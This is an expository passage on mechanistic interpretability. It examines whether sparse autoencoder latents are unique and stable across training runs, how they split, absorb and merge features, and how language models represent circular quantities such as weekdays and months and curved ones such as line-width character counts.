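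Labels also leave out how a network computes the thing they name. Smith notes that a latent labelled "Arabic" might respond only to the alphabet, or it might be sensitive to Arabic grammar, and ordinary Arabic text would activate it either way. Persian text would help to distinguish these possibilities, because Persian uses almost the same letters but has a different grammar. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied also fires on Persian and Urdu, which suggests that "Arabic script" was the right label, rather than "Arabic".

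## Is there only one right set of units?

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations might contain different latents with equally good labels, which shouldn't happen if the uniqueness claim is true. Accurate labels therefore don't show that a set of latents is the only right one. Directions are called identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, apart from their order, sign and scale.

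### Finding a direction and reading its value

Someone can read a feature's value without knowing its direction. In the earlier example with French texts, the probe that read the French feature perfectly had weights 45 degrees away from the direction that stored the feature. A successful probe may also add up several units, as the probe for legal texts did with the units for contracts and court rulings.

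Conversely, a sparse autoencoder can have the right feature directions and reconstruct an activation perfectly but still get the features' values wrong, as *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the values 0.5, 1 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with exactly these directions, whose encoder takes dot products and applies a ReLU, returns the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These values reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now ranks below the first, and the third has disappeared.

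A latent can also have the right atom and never fire when it should, because separate weights in the encoder determine when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests this on artificial data with known features. In Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, 22 features had a matching atom with a cosine above 0.9, but 2 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, up to 17 never did. Most of the studies below compare atoms, so they are much better evidence about directions than about when latents fire.

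### What it takes to fix the directions

Suppose two independent features lie at right angles, and the values of each follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The activations form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no method can recover the two directions, even with unlimited data. If each feature is instead zero 99% of the time, nearly all the nonzero activations lie on two lines, one along each feature's direction.

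Identifiability theorems make this reasoning exact by stating conditions under which there is only one right set of units. They usually assume that few features are active at once, that they vary roughly independently, and that the network combines them in a known way, normally as a sum of fixed directions.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses a condition from compressed sensing that ensures each activation can come from only one combination of at most k features. The condition is that no set of 2k or fewer feature directions can be combined to cancel out. If two different combinations of at most k features produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet the condition for k = 1, because no two are parallel, but not for k = 2, because all three add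 up to zero. Any m + 1 directions in m dimensions can cancel, so the condition can hold only if k is at most half of m.

Zhou and Klindt apply this to networks that learn to predict labels from hidden variables. They prove that if the layer has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, a network with the lowest possible loss represents the variables linearly, possibly mixed together. If the variables are also sparse and meet the condition above, sparse coding can undo the mixing. With too few dimensions, the best network is generally nonlinear and the guarantee no longer holds. In their experiments, the labels depended on 8 dimensions. Nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones when the layer had 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, but not when it had 8 or 10. A language model uses a few thousand dimensions to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so it could well have too few.

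They also give conditions under which the neurons themselves are the right units. In their model, each neuron represents one variable if there are exactly as many neurons as variables, activations can't be negative, and the network keeps activations small. This result also needs assumptions about how the variables arise, and a language model is unlikely to have exactly the right number of neurons.

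Other theorems deal with the autoencoder. Cui and colleagues assume that features are independent, equally likely to be active, and mixed linearly. They prove that if the autoencoder has as many latents as there are features, then as the chance of a feature being active approaches zero, the only optimal solution has the true directions as its atoms. When features are active more often, the autoencoder may get their values wrong, as in the example with three features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a more favourable result, which covers layers with more features than dimensions and doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance. But it limits how many features each input can contain, and it identifies the smallest set of features that satisfies its conditions.

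Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction error without finding any true feature. For example, suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary has four atoms along the diagonals: (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and their opposites. On the activation (1, 0), two latents have a value of 0.71 each, and their atoms, scaled by these values, add up to (1, 0). The dictionary also reconstructs every other activation in the plane exactly, although none of its atoms matches a feature's direction.

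Training can also get stuck before it reaches zero error. Tang and colleagues describe a dictionary for the same two features in which one latent fires on both and has an atom halfway between them, while the other latent never fires. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error. They propose tying some latents to known directions, which improved recovery in their experiments but requires knowing some of the directions in advance.

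Nobody has shown that a trained language model meets the assumptions behind the positive results. Features such as "December" and "Christmas" aren't independent, and some features are presumably thousands of times more common than others. The number of features active at once is unknown. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet the conditions for unique values. It also argues that their encoders are too simple to find the solutions the theory covers, so an ordinary autoencoder could fail even on activations that satisfied every assumption.

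According to Shi and colleagues, the framework of Klindt and colleagues (2026) combines identifiability theory, guarantees for sparse coding and measures of interpretability. Those measures can't make up for failed assumptions, since partly random dictionaries score nearly the same as ordinary ones. Letting the researcher choose the inputs may be more promising. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Liu (2026) that, for certain functions, noisy outputs on chosen inputs are enough to recover the directions, even if there are more directions than dimensions.

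### Six atoms or nine

A sparsity penalty would penalise the diagonal atoms, because they need latent values totalling 1.41 where the true atoms need 1. But it can also favour the wrong atoms, as it did with the cubes and eggs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues use a larger example, which they credit to Lewis Smith, that shows how this depends on dictionary size.

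Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own direction of length 1, with all six directions at right angles. A blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. A dictionary with six latents can learn one direction per latent, and a blue square then activates two latents with a value of 1 each. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one latent for each combination of colour and shape. The blue-square latent's direction is halfway between blue and square, and a blue square activates only this latent, with a value of 1.41.

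Both dictionaries rebuild all nine kinds of object exactly, but the latent values add up to 2 with six atoms and 1.41 with nine. The penalty therefore favours the combinations whenever the dictionary has enough atoms for them, even though the network represents colour and shape separately. The advantage grows with the number of properties. With three properties that take ten values each, 30 atoms would describe every object with a total of 3, while 1,000 atoms would reduce the total to 1.73.

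The result changes if colour and shape can also vary in strength. If blue has a value of 2 and square a value of 1, the atom for blue squares points in the wrong direction and leaves a squared error of 0.5. A small penalty then favours the six separate atoms. So whether a wide dictionary finds the network's own variables depends partly on how much those variables vary in the data.

If we counted the atoms in the whole dictionary instead of the activity on each input, we would rule out the nine combinations, because six atoms are enough. Preferring small dictionaries can therefore lead to a different set of units than preferring sparse activity.

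### Splitting, absorption and merging

A latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one, a pattern researchers call splitting. Leask and colleagues cite the example of a latent for base64 text that split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary characters. The larger dictionary could have found finer distinctions that the network makes, but splitting can also occur when the network makes no finer distinctions.

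Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. By construction, the only thing worth knowing about a point is which cluster it belongs to. But as Shi and colleagues report, a randomly built dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two, for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. Two latents can describe the centres of the clusters but not the random scatter around them, and a large dictionary can reduce the loss by fitting some of that scatter. The comparison assumed unlimited data, so collecting more points wouldn't change the result.

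They also found splitting in the language model GPT-2. In the task with Mary and John, the order of the two names is a single either-or property, but it was split across at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts, the sets mostly didn't overlap, and no one could identify what the prompts in a set had in common. The latents could still have separate roles in the model, but Shi and colleagues found no study that had established this.

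#### Absorption

In absorption, a latent for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs with that feature because a latent for a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues (2025) derived absorption for two features where one implies the other. Suppose x is 1 for words that start with S and y is 1 for the word "short". The activation (x, y) is (1, 1) for "short", (1, 0) for other words that start with S, and (0, 0) for words that don't start with S.

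Consider a dictionary with two latents:

- latent 1 has the value ReLU(x − δy) and the atom (1, 0)
- latent 2 has the value y and the atom (δ, 1)

When δ is 0, these are simply the two features. For any δ between 0 and 1, the dictionary rebuilds "short" as

(1 − δ) × (1, 0) + 1 × (δ, 1) = (1, 1)

so the reconstruction is always exact. But the two latent values add up to 2 − δ, which falls as δ grows. Other S words cost 1 whatever δ is. The penalty therefore pushes δ towards 1, where latent 1 is silent on "short" and latent 2 represents both the word and its first letter.

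If we keep the length of the atom (δ, 1) at 1, the total for "short" becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ grows from 0 to 1. The drop therefore doesn't depend on the atom getting longer. Superposition isn't the cause either, because the two feature directions are at right angles. The effect requires only a penalty on activity and a feature that implies another.

Shi and colleagues describe a matching case that Chanin and colleagues found in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1). It did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Ablating the "short" latent there lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while ablating any other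 latent changed this difference by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the first-letter direction from the "short" latent's atom, so the atom carried the letter as well as the word.

This is strong evidence for one latent. Across a broader set of dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. However, these rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and all the tests concern first letters. Someone who read only the S latent's strongest examples would see nothing wrong, because they would all start with S.

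#### Merging

Dictionaries that are too narrow have a different problem, which is that they can merge separate features even without a sparsity penalty. Suppose half of the inputs have only the first feature, giving the activation (1, 0), and the other half have both, giving (1, 1). If a dictionary with a single latent learned the pure atom (1, 0), its average squared error would be 0.5. The atom (0.85, 0.53), a mixture of both features, reduces the error to 0.19, so training will learn the mixture instead.

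Calling a merged atom a mistake assumes that the network represents the features separately. If the network merges them, as the toy model with two common and important features did, the merged atom describes the network correctly.

Narrow dictionaries merge units and wide ones split and absorb them, so we can't expect to find the right units just by choosing the right width. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues (2025) of more than 200 dictionaries. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and description scores for every design, but worsened absorption for all but one. The exception, Matryoshka, trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. This imposes a hierarchy from general to specific, even if the network doesn't have one.

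### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether trained dictionaries contain what they call canonical units. Such units would be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none can be broken down further). They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

To test completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding a latent should improve the reconstruction if it captures something missing, and worsen it if it duplicates what the smaller dictionary already represents, because the same part of the activation is then counted twice. When they added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to their closest match tended to improve the reconstruction. Adding all of these reduced the squared error by almost 10%.

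One of the new latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's squared error exceeded the larger one's by 0.48 when this latent was inactive and by 0.77 when it was active. So the smaller dictionary was missing something that a difference in resolution alone doesn't explain. The boundary between new and familiar latents is less clear. The researchers set it at a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 after looking at the results.

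To test whether a sparse autoencoder's atoms can be broken down further, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on them, treating each atom as if it were an activation. The first autoencoder had 49,152 atoms. The second had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each atom, and it explained 55.47% of the variance of the atoms. It broke down an atom for Albert Einstein, for example, into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time.

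Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions couldn't be compressed nearly this well, so the atoms clearly share structure. The atoms' parts also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on the activations, as we would expect if wide dictionaries learn combinations like "blue square". But distinct features can share structure too, as related words did in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder. The Einstein atom might therefore resemble the scientist atom even if the network represents Einstein as a separate unit. The test examined only the atoms, not how the network uses them, and it left almost half of their variance unexplained.

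The results are evidence against canonical dictionaries. In the GPT-2 experiments, the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and many latents in the larger one looked like combinations. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist and could be found by another method.

### Same data, different starting weights

A simpler test of uniqueness is to train the same autoencoder twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. If the data and the method determine the directions, both runs should find the same ones. In published results, the runs range from agreeing almost completely to mostly disagreeing.

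*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reported the lowest agreement. It paired the latents of two runs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by atoms, and counted a pair as shared only if both methods produced it with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders and recorded how often each latent's atom had a close match in the other runs. The table compares the main settings of both papers with a control by Leask and colleagues. The control's dictionary width comes from Shi and colleagues.

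| Study | Model | Latents | How training keeps few latents active | Share with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | 3,072 | penalty | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | fixed number | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | about 32,000 | fixed number | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | fixed number | 30% |

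The stricter matching rule explains little of this range. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they compared each latent with its nearest neighbour, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that one-to-one pairing hardly changed which latents matched.

Width matters more. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents to the Pythia autoencoder. The way training enforces sparsity matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. When training kept 64 latents active on each input, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. When training used a sparsity penalty instead, with about the same number active, 81% were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Leask and colleagues' 94% came from a small dictionary trained with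 a penalty, the combination most likely to produce agreement between runs.

More training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

#### What the runs disagree about

Some latents that appear in only one run are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Even when they compared nine runs, about 35% of the latents in each run had no match in any of the others.

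In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents contribute less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones fire less often, and this still did much less damage to both than removing the stable latents. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of words (39%, against 11% for stable latents). If this holds for larger models, different runs mostly find the same units among those that matter most, but nobody has yet shown this for the dictionary with 131,000 latents.

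Unstable latents may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes. With so many directions in one plane, a sum of several can usually be written as a sum of others, so the data give little reason to prefer one set.

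The atoms of unstable latents in GPT-2 also occupied a similar region from run to run. But that region's effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance, so knowing the region doesn't narrow down the units very much. Gerasimov and colleagues say their artificial example shows one way instability can arise, and doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

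They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The autoencoders' latents could still get high description scores, as in Heap and colleagues' tests, but the share of latents that were stable across runs collapsed. Agreement between runs therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned.

#### Agreement that comes from the starting point

Two runs can also agree because they started with the same atoms. According to Shi and colleagues, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined a design that had seemed unusually stable, in which atoms are tied to typical examples in the data. Every run began with the same atoms, so the distance between runs was zero before training. When Brzozowski and Chung chose each run's starting atoms independently, the design was no more stable than others in their setting.

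The same problem affects Gemma Scope, a popular public collection of autoencoders. Its creators told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every autoencoder. An earlier study had matched latents between neighbouring layers in this collection, and its success probably depended partly on the shared seed.

The training objective can also affect stability. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trained some dictionaries to preserve the model's output without having to copy the activation. It reports that training was robust to the random seed for every objective. In Shi and colleagues' narrower reading, dictionaries trained only to preserve the output learned different features in different runs, while those that also had to match activations in the model learned similar ones. This would make sense, because many different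 changes to an activation can leave the output almost unchanged.

High agreement between training runs wouldn't prove that the units are right, because every run of a dictionary with nine latents could learn the same nine combinations of colour and shape. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because the network could have one true set of units that training often misses. Most designs missed the true units in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests.

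### Do different networks share units?

If the units reflect the world or the task more than the details of training, different networks should share many of them. Latents from two networks are harder to compare than latents from two runs on the same network, because their atoms lie in different spaces and the angle between them is meaningless. Researchers can instead check whether the latents fire on the same inputs.

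There is some evidence that different networks share units. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who identified corresponding latents in language models with different architectures. Zhou and Klindt cite reports of neurons for the same specific concepts in different models, and in both models and brains. These are individual matches, so they don't show what fraction of their units networks share.

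Zhou and Klindt's theorem gives a reason to expect a weaker kind of agreement. If two networks represent the same variables z as a₁ = A₁z and a₂ = A₂z, and A₁ can be inverted, then

a₂ = A₂A₁⁻¹a₁

so the activations of one network are a linear function of the activations of the other. But this map carries any dictionary from one network to the other, whether its atoms are the colours and shapes or the nine combinations. Two networks could therefore contain the same information in nearly the same arrangement without our knowing which units either of them uses. If researchers train the same kind of autoencoder on both, its bias may also produce matching latents.

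A fair test would need untrained networks as a control, because latents for single words such as "file" would probably match even between two untrained networks. Matches that appear only after training, especially for properties that can't be identified from a single word, would be better evidence that networks learn the same units.

### Are they all correct at different resolutions?

Several sets of units could be correct at once, just as a map of countries and a map of cities can both be accurate. Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest that researchers look for useful ways to divide activations into categories, which can themselves be divided further. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and using whichever suits the task.

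The reply works well for some cases of splitting. If one latent responds to chemical elements and a larger dictionary has a latent for each element, the two descriptions are compatible, and we can recover the general latent by adding up the specific ones. Peng and colleagues' result also fits this view, because most latents in one of their smaller autoencoders had a match in every larger one.

Nesting smaller units inside larger ones works less well for colours and shapes, because "blue square" belongs equally to "blue" and "square", whereas a city belongs to only one country. With three colours and three shapes, the nine combinations contain the same information as the six separate units, but they give a different account of what the network represents. If the network computes colour and shape separately, only the six units show this.

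Absorption is even harder to defend as a difference in resolution. The exceptions in a latent for "words that start with S, except short" depend on which other latents the dictionary contains, and the latent isn't a coarse version of anything. A missing latent, like the one for "make sure", is an omission rather than a difference in resolution.

Different resolutions also can't explain why two runs of the same width learn different latents. Those latents are better compared to the axes on a map, where north and east are convenient but not the only choice. If they are a choice of axes within a shared plane, several dictionaries can describe the plane correctly, but there is no particular reason to count any individual latent as a unit. The plane itself might be the unit, just as the unit for the hour of the day might be a circle that many latents can cover.

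## Units with more than one dimension: circles and curves

Many latents can together cover a circle, but no single latent represents the whole circle. The claim that each feature is a single number rules out circular features. To test this claim, we need a way to tell one two-dimensional feature from two separate one-dimensional features.

### When a feature can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition. A feature with several dimensions assigns a point to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

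- a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- a and b never occur together, in the sense that b is always zero on one set of inputs, which therefore takes up fewer dimensions than the rest.

If no rotation and shift does this, the feature is irreducible. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example of the first condition. Their example of the second is a dog's breed, if each breed has its own dimension.

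A feature can lie on a circle and still be reducible. In the layer with the cubes and eggs, the four kinds of object are at (3, 4), (−3, 4), (3, −4) and (−3, −4), all on a circle of radius 5. If they are equally common, the two coordinates are independent, so the circle reduces to colour and shape.

Seven days spaced evenly around a circle pass the independence test because no rotation makes their two coordinates independent. If the coordinates were independent, every value of the first would occur with every value of the second, so the points would form a rectangular grid. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a grid on a circle has at most four points, which is too few for seven days or twelve months.

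The second condition is too strict for separate points, because we can always draw a line through two of the days and call the distance from that line b. So Engels and colleagues measure the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around a line (or, with more dimensions, a flat surface). The share is 2/7 for seven equally common days on a circle. It is 6/7 for seven equally common breeds with a dimension each, because the greyhound coordinate is zero for the other six breeds. A lower share is better evidence that the feature is irreducible.

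Engels and colleagues acknowledge that both tests are purely statistical, and the number of dimensions affects the result. If we confined the seven breeds to a plane and spaced them evenly around a circle, they would get the same scores as the days of the week.

### Days and months

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder atoms that had high cosine similarity to each other, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes the rebuilt points formed. They expected an irreducible feature to produce a group of similar atoms because the sparsity penalty discourages rebuilding every point with the same two atoms.

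In GPT-2, this revealed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, it revealed the days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components of a group. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues first found the GPT-2 circles by eye. When they then scored 1,000 groups with the two tests, the group for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind. Such features may be rare, they may have more than two dimensions, or the grouping may miss them.

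A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day n at the angle n × 360°/7. Adding some number of days then means turning by the matching angle. To find the day three days after Saturday, start with

Saturday: (−0.22, −0.97)

three days: (−0.90, 0.43)

The formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum of two angles give

first coordinate: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(0.43) = 0.62

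second coordinate: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(0.43) = 0.78

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Adding three days to Saturday is then a rotation of three-sevenths of a turn, which ends at Tuesday. If the days were numbered 0 to 6 along a line, the same sum would be 5 + 3 = 8, and the network would have to subtract 7 to get Tuesday. Neither coordinate is much use alone, since the first is −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday.

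To test whether models use their circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They paired each day of the week with every delay from one to seven days, and each month with every delay from one to twelve months.

| Model | Day prompts answered correctly | Month prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
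| GPT-2 small | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day prompts and 12 of the month prompts right. So GPT-2 has the circles but can't do this arithmetic with them.

In the other two models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activation at the word for the starting day to that day's point on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, and checked whether the model favoured the answer for the new day. In early layers, this had nearly as much effect as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the new day. It usually had more effect than copying only the first five principal components. That comparison is slightly unfair to the principal components, because copying them left the rest of the original activation in place, which could counteract the edit.

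They also repeated the test with the plane the autoencoder had found. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to these prompts. In layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked (2.32), while the plane fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect. This is good evidence that Mistral and Llama read the starting day from a plane. It doesn't show that they find the answer by rotating around a circle, since a later layer could read the day from the plane and look up the answer in a table.

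In Mistral, the circle also has positions between the days. The activation for "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday, and the one for "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a network computing with a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model has to start a new line. The model receives the text as tokens without character counts, so it has to compute them.

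The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe after layer 1, which uses a single direction, still explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count because the curve moves steadily along that direction as it winds through the others.

The dictionary represents the curve with ten latents, each active over its own range of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. At most counts two latents are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Together, the ten atoms reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each atom.

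A straight line would store the count poorly, because fitting 150 positions on it would require either very large activations or gaps so small that they are easily lost in noise. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without making any activation much longer than the others.

#### Turning the curve

The curve also makes comparison easier. The model stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, compare positions on the two curves. A head applies its weights to the activations at both tokens, and the dot product of the results determines how much it takes from the earlier token.

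Suppose the count and the width both lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. A count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. The dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it peaks when the count reaches 50, too late for a warning. If the head first turns every count by another 10°, the peak comes at a count of 45, with five characters left. The same turn works for a width of 80. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would not show how close the line is to its end. The product is 2,250 with five characters left (45 × 50) and 2,400 with fifty left (30 × 80).

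Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. Before a head applies its weights, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the count equals the width, but even then their cosine is only about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

One head isn't enough to separate all the values that matter. In the toy example, three and seven characters remaining are both 4° from the peak, so the head gives the same output for both. One of the real heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model uses several heads with different turns, and the sum of their outputs does separate these values.

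The last step, deciding whether the next word fits on the line, needs less curvature. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

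Interventions support this account. Removing the subspace for the character count damaged predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Six dimensions were enough to produce this change.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) provides weaker evidence by comparing ways of fine-tuning a model to break lines. The average error was 7.3 characters when the training target was an idealised helix and 7.9 when it was the count as a single number. Training on the task itself reduced the error to 4.6, so the task requires more than an ideal helix.

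### How dictionaries cover a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways for a dictionary to represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same atoms are active at every point. In tiling, each atom covers one patch of the manifold. They divide tiling into shattering, where the patches barely overlap, and dilution, where many redundant atoms overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

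The days of the week show why training tends to produce tiling. Latents can't be negative, so a simple way to capture the circle is with four atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Tuesday then has latent values of 0.62 and 0.78, which total 1.40, and the average total over the week is 1.27. With one atom per day, the total is always 1. A sparsity penalty therefore favours seven atoms over four, even if the network treats the day as one quantity.

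Bhalla and colleagues first tested dictionaries on artificial activations made by summing points from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. The dictionaries came closest to capturing the shapes with about four active latents per input. They shattered the shapes with fewer active latents and diluted them with more.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five dictionary designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Two use a penalty or a threshold on each latent. The others are BatchTopK, Matryoshka and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per input. For each of several quantities, including days, years, colours and temperatures, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the variance in that quantity's manifold these explained. Averaged over the designs, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number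 of dimensions the manifold occupies. They conclude that these dictionaries dilute manifolds.

The designs also divide the manifolds differently. For the days, the regions where each TopK latent is strongest look like slices of a pie, while the regions for the design with a penalty have straight boundaries. For the years, which form a helix, most designs learned some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which are active every ten years. These latents are easy to name, so the latents that tile a manifold can pass a test of meaningfulness even if none of their descriptions mention the curve.

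Tiling can make steering fail. If we add the atom for Tuesday to an activation at Saturday, we get

(−0.22, −0.97) + (0.62, 0.78) = (0.40, −0.19)

If the days of the week lie on a circle, adding Tuesday's vector to Saturday's gives a point about halfway between Sunday and Monday, and less than half as far from the centre as any of the seven days. To move from Saturday to Tuesday, we have to either subtract Saturday's vector as well or move along the circle. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama from one day's average activation to the next day's, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, and found that the model's predictions changed smoothly.

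They also compared dictionaries with each other and found that the atoms matched poorly, but the latents' activity on a given manifold matched well. This fits the earlier finding that runs with different seeds can produce different latents that lie in the same plane. The match is weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses the manifold, because any dictionary that rebuilds the activations accurately has to preserve the manifold's shape either way.

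### Twelve features that look like a circle

A circle can also arise from features that are all one-dimensional. Prieto and colleagues generated data with twelve on-or-off features, one for each month, in which neighbouring months tended to occur together. They trained autoencoders to compress the twelve values into fewer dimensions and rebuild them. When the compressed layer had fewer than six dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

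The circle forms because correlated features can improve each other's readings, as "December" did for "Christmas". Suppose the layer has two dimensions and the months point in directions 30° apart, each with a squared length of 1/6. The decoder reads a month as the dot product of the activation with that month's direction, plus a constant we can ignore here. If a text mentions only January, the reading for January is 1/6, or 0.17. If it also mentions December and February, each adds 0.87 × 1/6 (0.87 is the cosine of 30°), and the reading rises to 0.46. The reading for July falls to −0.46.

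If a text mentions all twelve months, the contributions cancel. Prieto and colleagues call the helpful kind of overlap constructive interference.

The circle also uses smaller weights, so training that penalizes large weights favours it. The squared lengths of its twelve directions add up to 2, compared with 12 for perpendicular directions of length 1. In the experiment, an autoencoder with a ReLU switched to pairs of opposite directions when it had between six and ten dimensions. With twelve, the circle disappeared and each month had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

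The same thing happens with real text. In a 1,000-dimension version of the Wikipedia autoencoder, the directions for the months formed a circle, and a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the month words. A principal component analysis of the word data alone also gave a circle, so the pattern is in the text before any network is trained on it.

This is a serious alternative explanation for the circles in language models. If each activation contains only one month, twelve separate features arranged this way produce twelve points around a circle, and those points pass the statistical tests for an irreducible feature. It would also explain why GPT-2 has circles that it can't use for arithmetic, although it might use them for something else.

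### Telling the two accounts apart

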